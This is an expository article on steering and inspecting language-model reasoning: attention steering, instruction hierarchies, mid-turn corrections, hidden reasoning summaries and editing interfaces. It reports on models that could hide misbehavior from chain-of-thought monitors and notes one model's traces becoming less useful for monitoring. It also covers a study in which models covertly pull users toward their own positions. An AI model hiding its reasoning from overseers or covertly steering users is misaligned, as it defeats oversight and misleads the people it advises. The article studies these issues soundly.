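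PRISM-Δ also worked fairly well with careless highlighting. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the marked tokens with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to 89.8%, still well above the 79.8% without steering. These tests allowed at most 128 tokens of output, so they don't show whether a highlight keeps its effect through a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

### Where attention steering fails

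Steering the wrong heads can be worse than not steering. When Zhang and colleagues applied PASTA to every head of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse on the JSON task than with an ordinary prompt. When Li and colleagues tried SEKA with random directions and no selection of heads, Qwen3-4B's score for changing pronouns fell from 93.1 to 42.0. SpotLight acts on every head without this damage, perhaps because its changes are much smaller.

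If the setting is too strong, the model neglects unmarked text that it needs. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a simplified model of attention. Suppose m marked statements and n unmarked ones all bear on the next step, and steering multiplies the weight of each marked statement by M. Each unmarked statement then gets a 1 / (mM + n) share of the attention. With one marked statement, nine unmarked ones and M = 100, that share falls from 0.10 to about 0.009. If the share falls low enough, the unmarked statements no longer affect the output. The running cost of the heat pump is 0.30 × 4,000, so a model that attends only to the marked price can't calculate it.

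Experiments also show that a model can follow the marked instruction but do worse on the rest of the task. Guardieiro and colleagues told a Llama 3 model to sound sad and asked how it defined art. With SpotLight's target at 0.2, the model gave a gloomy answer about art. At 0.4, it wrote about being sad and didn't answer the question. PASTA had a similar problem with GPT-J on the JSON task. In its stronger setup, 91.5% of the answers were valid JSON, but only 18.6% gave the right occupation, compared with 25.1% of answers to an ordinary prompt.

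Steering can also make the writing repetitive. In the occupation task, Ge and colleagues scored the variety of word sequences in Qwen3-4B's output at 4.64 without steering, 3.68 with SEKA and 4.13 with PRISM-Δ.

The right strength is hard to know in advance. The best strength for PRISM-Δ ranged from 0.05 to 6.00 in most of the tests. For one model and task it was negative, so weakening the supposedly relevant part of the key worked better than strengthening it. The researchers found these values by trying many on hundreds or thousands of examples with known answers. An ordinary user can't do that for a single question, so a highlighting tool would need defaults that work across many tasks. Nobody has yet shown that such defaults exist for PRISM-Δ.

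PASTA needs access to the model's attention weights and SEKA needs access to its keys. Ordinary commercial chat products provide neither, so their users can only mark text with words and symbols.

### Attending to a claim and judging it

Steering a model toward a claim doesn't make it better at telling whether the claim is true. The first column of scores in the table comes from CounterFact, a dataset in which the marked "new fact" is usually false. One prompt says that Kevin Garnett used to be a professional basketball player and is now a professional baseball player, with the second statement marked. The model succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to "baseball" than to "basketball" as the next word. Garnett played basketball, so the score of 99.1% means that SEKA almost always got the model to favor the marked claim over what it had learned in training.

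This is useful when the user has better information than the model, such as a recent bill. But if the user highlights an old web page that gives the price as 0.20, the same method will push the model toward 0.20. SpotLight's better answers to the ten-paragraph questions also depended on marking the relevant facts, which the dataset had already identified.

A user may also highlight a sentence because it looks wrong, but none of these methods distinguishes doubt from approval. Highlighting 0.20 in the model's own calculation could make the model rely on that figure more. A user who doubts the price would do better to highlight the bill, or to tell the model to check the figure against it.

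## Instructions before and during a response

In any chat product, a user can tell the model in writing whether to use a price or check it, with an instruction such as "use 0.30 per kWh, the price on my bill" or "check the price in step 3 against my bill". Highlighting the price doesn't make this distinction. But the model usually also has instructions from the company that trained it and the company that built the product, and these can conflict with what the user wants.

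### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI's rules for such conflicts are in its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. The company announced a major revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command, in which each instruction has an authority level and the model should follow the one with higher authority in a conflict. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A developer is a person or company that builds a product on the model. Developers usually put their instructions in a system message, which the model receives before the conversation starts and users normally don't see.

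The Spec also contains many defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else.

| Level | Example | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's firm rules | No help with making a bomb | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer's instructions | Discuss only home heating | OpenAI's firm rules, but not users |
| User's instructions | Show every step of the calculation | Developers and OpenAI's firm rules |
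| User-level defaults | Be truthful and objective | Developers and users, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline-level defaults | Tone and style | Developers and users, even without saying so |

The last two rows differ in how explicit a user has to be. If someone writes cheerfully about heat pumps, the model may answer cheerfully, but it should not leave out the drawbacks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user or developer who wants an answer from one point of view has to request it. The model should not adopt that point of view just because doing so is likely to please the person.

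A heat pump seller could therefore instruct its assistant to argue for heat pumps, and a visitor to its website might not know. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover products other companies build on the same models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged. One exception is the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions, which moved from the highest level to the user level. The new version also covers mistaken instructions in more detail. A passage Mowshowitz quotes describes a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants as "substituting its own judgment". If a user insists on 0.20 but the attached bill shows 0.30, the model should point out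 the difference and let the user decide.

Another new part covers memories and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that preferences the model infers from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If a model has inferred from past chats that a user likes short answers, it should still write out all six steps when the user asks for them. It should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If the user asks how the model used earlier context, it should answer completely and accurately.

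The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it, partly because training lags behind the document and can't cover every situation.

### Whether models follow this order

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured how models respond when the system message and the user's message conflict. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in ordinary prose, and used a program to check which one the model had followed. They put one instruction from each pair in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. For comparison, they also tested each instruction alone, and both together in the user's message. With 50 tasks and several ways of wording the conflict, this came to 114,800 prompts for each of eight open-weight models.

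Every model followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When two instructions conflicted, models followed the one in the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. These rates could partly reflect a preference for one instruction over the other, or for whichever comes first. Comparing them with the rates when both instructions are in the user's message helps separate such preferences from the authority of the system message.

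| Model | Effect of using the system message, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

When instructions conflicted, Llama was less likely to follow one if it came from the developer. For Gemma 3, the source made almost no difference, possibly because the model has no separate system message and the developer's text is added to the user's. So whose instructions take priority depends on how a company trains its model and formats the messages. A rule that restricts users of one product might do very little in another.

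The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from Llama's activations which instruction it would follow. The best probe was right 97% of the time using only the activations just before Llama began to write. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording and which side each instruction was on reached 80%. The activations therefore carried information about the outcome beyond these features of the prompt, even though Llama usually followed the user.

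Activation steering could also change the outcome. On four of the conflicts, adding a direction averaged from four probes raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, though compliance hardly changed in two of the eight arrangements tested. Another direction separated the outcomes best but raised compliance only to 15.6%, so a direction that predicts a choice well may be a poor way to control it. The steering tests used a single small model, and all 41 conflicts concern features such as format, wording and style, so the results may not apply to large commercial models or to safety rules.

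### Instructions about the reasoning

A user may want to control the reasoning as well as the answer, for example by telling the model not to consider grants while it works out the running cost. Researchers from OpenAI and several universities tested whether models can follow similar instructions. Their test suite, CoT-Control, pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with a rule for the reasoning trace and checks whether the trace follows it. The rule may be to write only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words, or add a given word to every sentence.

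OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Across the frontier models, between 0.1% and 15.4% of reasoning traces obeyed the rule given for the chain of thought. The models had usually understood the rule, because many traces included a remark that the model was breaking it, followed by further violations.

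Models follow the same kind of rule much more often in their answers than in their reasoning. The researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 61.9% of the time in its answers and 2.7% in its reasoning. The abstract of the conference version, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), gives 5% for the reasoning, on instructions such as not using the word "chromosome" when working on a genetics problem. A user who bans a word is therefore much more likely to keep it out of the answer than out of the reasoning.

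Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer and when the problems were harder. It also fell during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. For one open model, OLMo-3-7B, it dropped by more than a factor of ten during that training. One plausible explanation is that the training reinforces whatever reasoning leads to a correct result, regardless of its style, but OpenAI says it doesn't know the cause. Larger models complied somewhat more than smaller ones, with less improvement at the largest sizes. The researchers also used an automatic search to find prompts that raised compliance, but the gains mostly disappeared on new types of rule.

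OpenAI considers this good news because developers read reasoning traces to check on a model's behavior. A trace may show that a model working as an agent is doing something its user didn't ask for. If a model can't change its reasoning on request, it may also be unable to hide such signs, so whoever oversees the model can trust the trace more, though the user loses some control. The test is only an indirect measure because it covers how well models follow harmless instructions about form and wording. OpenAI also notes that low scores alone don't guarantee useful traces.

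The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports figures from OpenAI's documentation of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for traces 10,000 characters long. However, OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that this model can control its reasoning more than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and that its traces have become less useful for monitoring. The March results are therefore an unreliable guide to what GPT-6 models can do.

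CoT-Control also doesn't test whether a model uses facts such as "Electricity costs 0.30 per kWh" from the user's instructions in its calculations, so these results don't show that models ignore them. An instruction not to consider grants is closer to what CoT-Control tests. The model might consider grants anyway and leave them out of its answer, and most users of commercial products couldn't tell, because those products hide the raw reasoning. With an open-weight model, the user can write the wanted words directly into the reasoning trace instead of asking for them.

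### Advice that leans toward the model's choice

Some questions have no correct answer, such as whether to replace a working gas boiler for the sake of the climate. A user might expect the model to set out the considerations fairly, or to follow the user's inclination. *Advising or Convincing* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) tests how far models instead pull the user toward the model's own position. It covers six models and 220 questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and trust in AI.

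The researchers first made each model choose between two opposing statements, six times for each question. The more frequent choice counted as the model's position. They stress that this is a result of their procedure and doesn't show that the model has a belief. They then put the same question to the model in new conversations, in three ways:

- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
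- **Hypothetical:** the user describes the question as somebody's dilemma and mentions leaning toward one side.
- **Advice:** the user has to make the decision and mentions leaning toward one side.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4. Positive scores mean that the reply favors the side the model chose. Let s₁ be the score when the user asks for or leans toward that side, and s₂ the score when the user asks for or leans toward the other one. The study calculates:

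- influence of the model's position: m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2
- influence of the user's request: d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose a model's position is to keep the boiler. Its reply scores +3 when the user leans toward keeping it and −1 when the user leans toward replacing it. Then m is 1 and d is 2, so the reply mostly follows the user but also favors keeping the boiler. A model that always argued the user's preferred side would have m = 0 and d = 4.

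In the advocacy framing, all six models came close to this, with an average d of 3.87 and an m near zero, so they can argue well for either side. In the other two framings, replies followed the user less and favored the model's position more. In hypothetical cases, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's view 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% when it had chosen the same side. Replies gave one-sided praise to the opposing view 36% and 4% of the time, respectively.

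Few replies revealed this. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own. Claude Sonnet 5 stated one in 42% of its critical replies and Muse Glimmer 30B in none. A user who reads that a plan has serious drawbacks may not realize that the model would have been much less critical if it had chosen the plan itself.

Models differed most visibly on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly supported whatever the user favored, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer each gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy.

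GPT-5.6 Terra's behavior doesn't fit OpenAI's stated aims well. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction should change, and a user who mentions leaning one way hasn't asked for a one-sided reply.

In the three open-weight models, Pradhan and colleagues could also predict from the activations whether the user's side matched the model's choice. Steering the activations against that choice reversed the hypothetical replies of two models. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. The same steering made almost no difference in advocacy, where the models already argued for whichever side they were given.

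The percentages may not carry over directly to everyday use. The researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, used a single English template for each framing, and tested only the first reply in a conversation. Models did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check them against. The study measured only what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Still, the contrast with advocacy suggests a simple precaution. Instead of asking "should I replace my boiler?", a user can ask for the best case for each side in two separate conversations. Both cases should be close to full strength, though the user then has to weigh them.

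### Setting how long a model reasons

Besides written instructions, some products offer a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons for a response. OpenAI's sample request for GPT-6 Astra sets it to "medium". The available range depends on the model. Pradhan and colleagues could turn reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, but could only reduce it to the lowest setting for Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer. Ministral 14B has no reasoning mode.

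The effort setting doesn't let the user choose which step the model corrects. With more effort, the model might compare the assumed price with an attached bill, but it might equally use the extra tokens on the house's heat demand. If the user hasn't supplied a bill, more reasoning can't establish what this household pays. More effort can also reduce control, since longer reasoning in CoT-Control made models worse at following rules about the trace.

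### Adding an instruction while the model works

A long response gives the user time to notice a mistake or remember something. In November 2025, OpenAI added an update button to ChatGPT so users could add details to a long-running request without restarting it. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking began to show a plan at the start of longer tasks, so users could react before the answer arrived. If the plan for the heat pump question mentions using a typical electricity price, the user can send the actual price before the model finishes the calculation. But the plan may be too general to mention the price, and the model may not follow it.

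With the GPT-6 models, OpenAI made mid-turn steering available to developers building their own products. GPT-5.6 and earlier models don't support it in this form. According to OpenAI's documentation, it works as follows:

1. The developer's application opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and requests a response. The service sends back an ID for that response.
2. The user writes a new message while the response is running. The application sends it over the same connection with the response's ID.
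3. The service confirms that it has queued the message.
4. The service finishes the current output item, which could be a message or a request to use a tool. It also lets any of its own tools that are already running finish.
5. The service starts a new response that takes the message into account. The first response ends as "incomplete", with "steered" as the reason.

The first response counts as completed if it finishes before the service can interrupt it, and the new response can still follow. The confirmation in step 3 doesn't mean the model has acted on the message. The documentation gives no figures for how often the new response does what the user asked.

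Timing matters a great deal because steering mid-turn doesn't undo what the model has already done. Suppose the user writes "my bill says 0.30 per kWh", and the model is working as an agent that can search the web and book appointments.

| What is happening when the message arrives | What stays as it is | What the new response can do |
|---|---|---|
| The service is searching for electricity prices | The search runs to the end | Use 0.30 from the start of the calculation |
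| The model is writing that the pump saves 100 a year | The message with the wrong saving | Give the corrected loss of 300 |
| The agent has booked an installer | The booking | Offer to cancel it, if it has a tool for this |

In the second case, the user has two conflicting figures, and the first remains in the context. The product could help by marking the first answer as out of date, but the developer has to build that feature. In the third case, the correction may cost money. An early message is far more useful than a late one, which is a reason to show users a plan or the assumed figures before the model acts on them.

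Sometimes the application must act before the update can take effect. If the model is waiting for the application to return the customer's meter readings or approval to book the installer, the service keeps the user's message in the queue until the application returns the readings or a decision. It then places the message ahead of that result, so the model receives both together. A product that requests approval before each booking therefore gives the user a natural point to intervene.

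Mid-turn steering doesn't give the user extra authority. The service accepts only user messages through this channel, so under the Spec a late instruction still ranks below the developer's. Such an instruction can't change the reasoning effort either, because the automatic new response inherits the settings of the original request. Limits on tokens and tool use apply to each response separately, so a task that the user redirects several times can use far more of both than the original limits allow for one response.

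The service may also reject the update if the model doesn't support steering or too many messages are already waiting, and it won't try again. Queued messages exist only on the current connection, so a message may be lost if the connection drops before the new response starts. OpenAI advises developers to keep a record of what users send and compare it with the conversation history before resending anything. Otherwise, the chat window could still show the user's correction to 0.30 above an answer based on 0.20.

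## How much of the reasoning providers show

If a user has supplied the right price and the answer is still wrong, the reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for the mistake. Users can read the traces of open-weight models, but the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini return a summary at most. The companies' rules below apply to their APIs, the interfaces through which developers' software sends requests to a model. An app built on an API can't show its users more of the reasoning than the API returns.

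### Summaries instead of the trace

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic still returns only summaries. A different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them.

Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models include a summary of their reasoning by default. Newer models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Omitting it lets the answer start appearing sooner. The developer pays for all the reasoning tokens either way, and so can tell from the bill that the model reasoned at length, but not what it considered.

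Some Claude models also write short progress updates when they work as agents, telling the user what they have just found and what they will do next. In an update, the model might report that it has found a price of 0.20 and is about to calculate the running cost, which would let the user spot the error before the answer arrives. But the model can skip these updates, and the API returns a summary of each one instead of the original.

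Users can't reliably get around this by asking for the reasoning in the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a category of refusal for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and such requests may fail on several current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A developer can trigger a refusal by accident if a system message or tool description contains such a request. Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the model's actions. For example, "Write out your reasoning word for word" may fail, but "Which electricity price did you use, and where did you find it?" should be acceptable. The model's reply is new text, though, so it may not match what the model did the first time.

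Developers using OpenAI's hosted models also have to request a summary of the reasoning, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. In OpenAI's sample response to a question about the capital of France, the summary contains the answer, Paris, and a remark that this is well known. The rest is mostly about style, including whether to add "just a hint of that charm".

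Google's rules are similar. According to *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon among other models, the API returns only the final output by default. Developers can turn on summaries, but these may be empty if the model did little reasoning. Agent Studio, a Google tool for developers, shows summaries by default. Google Cloud says users of this tool see "the full thinking process", although the same page later calls the displayed text a summary. Its sample summary for a simple equation is in the first person and includes the words "My gut tells me to try factoring", so a reader could easily mistake it for the trace itself.

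### The encrypted copy

A model may need its earlier reasoning again, for example after it pauses to use a tool or when the user asks a follow-up question. The developer's software often has to send the whole conversation back with each request. All three companies let the software include the reasoning, but only in encrypted form. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted reasoning to a "save state" from which the model can resume.

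Anthropic calls its version a thinking block. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning trace and answer.
2. The API returns the answer and a thinking block. The block has a field for the summary, which may be empty, and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full trace.
3. The developer's software adds the user's next message and sends the conversation back, including the block.
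4. Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the context, if the model keeps reasoning from earlier turns.

The developer can't correct the reasoning trace by editing the thinking block. If the summary field came back empty, the developer could type "electricity costs 0.30" into it, but the API would ignore the text and the model would still receive the original reasoning, with its price of 0.20. The developer also can't delete the faulty part, because the API requires the thinking blocks from the latest response to be sent back complete and unaltered.

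On some models, the text before a reasoning block must also stay the same. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether a block comes back with the system message, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Suppose the model has reasoned from a user's first message, which gave the price as 0.20. If the developer's software changes the price in that message to 0.30 and sends it back with the old reasoning attached, the API returns an error on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

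The developer can avoid the error by choosing to drop the affected blocks. The request then succeeds, and the response identifies the missing blocks, but the model answers without that reasoning. It may have to repeat work, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix. The check applies to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

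OpenAI and Google don't reject the request in this situation. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes the reasoning if the developer has inserted or edited text before it, and explains the removal in the response. Adding a message at the end or deleting a whole message without editing the others doesn't trigger this. Google Cloud's *사고 서명*, a newer Korean version of Google's page, describes a similar rule for Gemini. The service leaves out the reasoning that no longer matches and processes the rest of the request.

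| Model | Raw reasoning | Summary | Earlier text changed, later reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not available | On request | Error, unless the developer chooses to drop the reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not available | On request | OpenAI removes the reasoning |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not available | On request | Google leaves out the reasoning |
| gpt-oss | Available to whoever runs it | Only if the developer adds one | The developer decides |

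A user can still correct the price in a new message, which passes all these checks but may leave the old reasoning in the context. The user can also correct the original message and discard everything after it, which leaves no later reasoning to fail the check.

### What open-weight models expose

The gpt-oss models write their reasoning and their answer in separate channels, called "analysis" and "final", and whoever runs the model can read both. OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning from the context on the turn after a final answer. In software that follows this guidance, an edit to the reasoning has to come before the model writes its answer. If someone waits for the answer, changes 0.20 to 0.30 in the trace and then asks a follow-up question, the software will remove the edited trace before the model sees it.

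Users can sometimes read a model's reasoning without running the model on their own hardware. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) obtained the reasoning of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus through a hosting company, Fireworks. Whether users can also edit the reasoning depends on the host.

People who use a chat product built on gpt-oss may still see none of the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users, because it could contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, with a second model to block harmful content, as in ChatGPT. A visitor to a heat pump seller's website might therefore see no more of the reasoning from gpt-oss than from a GPT-6 model. If the seller has told its assistant to argue for heat pumps, the raw reasoning might mention that instruction,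 which the visitor would have good reason to want to know about even though the seller would have a reason to hide it.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the user attaches a bill showing a price of 0.30, and the model still concludes that the pump saves 100 a year. The model may have overlooked the bill, read a cheaper night rate from it, or noted the price of 0.30 but then used 0.20. The raw reasoning might show which happened. A summary such as "compared the annual cost of both systems" would be accurate but wouldn't help the user find the mistake.

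*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) compared providers' summaries with the reasoning itself and found that the summaries are far shorter and can miss its substance.

Sometimes the provider returns no summary of the model's reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three kinds of prompt. The summary was empty in 50% of cases with the first, 20% with the second and 7% with the third. The models used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning on average, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 tokens of visible output. The researchers graded only the final answers because they considered the summaries too unreliable to score.

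*Measuring AI Accountability* scored summaries of the reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it describes the summaries as known to be unfaithful to the underlying reasoning. For the other four models, it scored the reasoning supplied by their host, Fireworks. A difference in scores between the two groups could therefore come from the summarizing model as well as the reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare how well commercial and open-weight models reason.

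### Why companies hide the reasoning

Anthropic says its new check is mainly meant to prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Reasoning traces are useful for this because they show the intermediate steps as well as the result. Anthropic describes unauthorized distillation on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and says altering earlier turns is a common technique. It also argues that a copied model could gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI also describes removing reasoning after edits as a safeguard against distillation.

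Hiding the reasoning also protects a company from competitors. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, notes in a VentureBeat article that rivals could use raw traces to train smaller, cheaper models. Commercial and safety reasons both support hiding the reasoning, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each one matters.

The policy also affects developers who aren't copying anything. Anthropic acknowledges legitimate reasons to change earlier text, such as shortening a long conversation or giving an agent different tools. It offers replacements for both, but neither gives the developer access to the trace. Anthropic's explanation gives no estimate of how much distillation the new check will prevent, so it is hard to weigh the benefit against the inconvenience.

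Privacy is a separate reason for some restrictions. Reasoning blocks may contain private information that someone sharing a conversation can't see because it is encrypted. On Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This protects people who share or leak a transcript, but it doesn't explain why users can't read the reasoning about their own questions.

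Harmful content is a stronger reason to filter a trace than to hide all of it. A company could remove dangerous instructions and still leave the electricity price visible. However, the filter could miss something, and a long trace takes more checking than a short summary.

Another argument for hiding reasoning traces is that showing them to customers would give a company a reason to train its models to make their reasoning polite and tidy. The models might then leave out the signs of bad behavior that developers look for when monitoring them. Hiding the traces removes some of this pressure, so they may remain more useful to the company's safety staff.

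However, a company could show its traces and still decide not to train models on how they look. Hiding traces from customers doesn't guarantee that the company avoids this training, and it makes the training harder for outsiders to notice. The argument for hiding traces seems stronger for a chat app with a huge audience than for developers who need the trace to find a fault.

### The developers' complaint

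When Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, developers protested on its forum. According to VentureBeat, one called the change a "massive regression", another could no longer diagnose problems accurately, and a third had to guess why the model had failed and repeatedly tried to fix it without success. Developers had also used the raw reasoning to improve their instructions to agents, where a mistake in one step can affect many later ones.

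Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and didn't affect how well the model worked. He said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, and presented the summaries as a first step toward giving developers access to reasoning through the API, which hadn't offered any before. His assurance about performance didn't address the developers' main objection, which was that they had lost a way to find errors.

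Kilpatrick accepted that some developers needed the raw reasoning. He said Google could explore bringing it back in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and could imagine it becoming a critical requirement as systems grew more complex. According to its current documentation, the API still offers only summaries, which developers are advised to use to understand failures. This works when the summary includes the mistaken step, but in the heat pump example, a summary without the price would leave the developer guessing again.

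Kambhampati questions how much developers lost. He says most users can't make sense of long raw traces, citing the 30 pages DeepSeek R1 wrote to solve a simple planning problem. He also doubts that these traces reliably explain how a model reached its answer. A summary may be easier to understand, but he points out that this doesn't make it an accurate account of what happened inside the model.

Although these are good reasons not to treat a raw trace as a complete explanation, a developer can still use it to look for specific errors. Searching 30 pages for the wrong price, "0.20", takes a few seconds. If it appears, the developer can supply the correct price, run the question several times and see whether the answer changes. With only a summary, the developer can still ask which price the model used, or require it to list every figure in its answer. That is often enough for a six-step calculation,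 but it's less reliable for an agent that has taken hundreds of steps, because the developer has to know in advance which figures to ask for.

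## Interfaces for reading and editing reasoning

A user who already suspects the price can search the trace for "0.20", but anyone else has to read it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided traces into steps of about a sentence each and found that the open-weight model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 456 steps per competition mathematics problem. Experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* complained about repetition and about self-corrections that made it hard to connect a conclusion to its premises.

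Several research groups have built interfaces that break the reasoning into parts. In *iToT* (Boyle, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), an early example, the model proposes and ranks possible next steps, and the user expands one of them or writes another. Some tools, such as *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025), only display a finished trace. The interfaces below also let the user change it. They need either the raw reasoning of an open-weight model or a model that writes its steps in the visible answer, because the large commercial services don't accept edits to the hidden trace.

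### Hippo

Hippo, the prototype from *Interactive Reasoning*, uses two models. DeepSeek-R1 writes the reasoning and the answer, while GPT-4o organizes the reasoning for display. It works as follows:

1. The user asks a question, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace.
2. GPT-4o adds tags that mark the topics in the trace and the branches within each topic. It receives the text in small pieces, because models organize long texts less reliably.
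3. The interface draws the tagged text as a tree. It shows a topic and everything under it before moving on to the next topic.
4. GPT-4o also tags passages where the user's preferences or circumstances would help. The tree stops growing at these points and asks for the user's view, which the user can give or skip.
5. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree, called nodes.
6. Hippo puts the edited text back in the place reserved for the model's reasoning, after the original question. DeepSeek-R1 then writes an answer.
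7. GPT-4o links each sentence of the answer to related nodes. When the user points at a sentence, the interface highlights those nodes.

In the paper's example, a user asks where to travel for spring break and budget comes up in the trace, so the user can state a budget before the model recommends anything. An early version of Hippo stopped at every node, which took too much of users' attention. Users were also frustrated when different branches led to nearly the same question, so the system now filters out close duplicates.

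The links in the last step are based on similar meaning, so they don't show what caused the model to write a sentence. In the heat pump example, Hippo might link "the pump saves 100 a year" to a node about grants because both concern saving money, even if the calculation ignored grants.

In a test of Hippo, 16 people each used it for one question and a plain-text version of the reasoning for another. Both questions were personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents who don't want help. Participants could edit the reasoning in both versions, so any difference should come from Hippo's tree, questions and links. They then rated statements from 1 to 7.

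| Statement | Editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| I was aware of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I read the response cautiously | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
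| I could see myself using this system | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

People felt more in control with Hippo and found the reasoning easier to follow, but they were not clearly more satisfied with the answers. The finding that they were more confident only just reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the study tested nine such statements, so it could easily be due to chance. More confidence also isn't necessarily an improvement. Seven participants said Hippo made them more cautious about the answer and seven said it made them less cautious, including one who trusted the answer more because they had spent longer on the reasoning. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study couldn't test whether Hippo helps people find mistakes.

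Participants seldom edited the tree unless Hippo asked them a question. With the plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Much of Hippo's benefit may therefore come from its questions, which depend on GPT-4o stopping in useful places. A neuroscientist who tried Hippo after the study found that it stopped where the model was unsure about a brain mechanism, and he had nothing to add. A greater concern for the heat pump user is that GPT-4o may not stop to ask about the price of 0.20 if the trace states it with no sign of uncertainty.

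### Steps that show what they depend on

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoids the second model by having the first one label its own steps. The prompt includes a solved problem in the required format. The model first lists the facts and question it found in the user's text. Each step then gives a goal, the premises it relies on and a partial result, and the last step gives the final result. The model numbers these parts and notes which earlier ones each part uses. A simple program turns the labels into a page of separate steps, or shows the plain text if the model gets the format wrong.

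Each step repeats whatever a reader needs to check it, which makes the text much longer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B wrote an average of 1,089 tokens per answer in this format and 345 in ordinary step-by-step text. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 95.9% and 95.3%. The format raised a much smaller Llama model's accuracy from 36.7% to 48.7%.

The heat pump calculation could look like this, leaving out the goals and the opening summary:

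| Step | Label | Text | Uses steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Premise | The house needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year | None |
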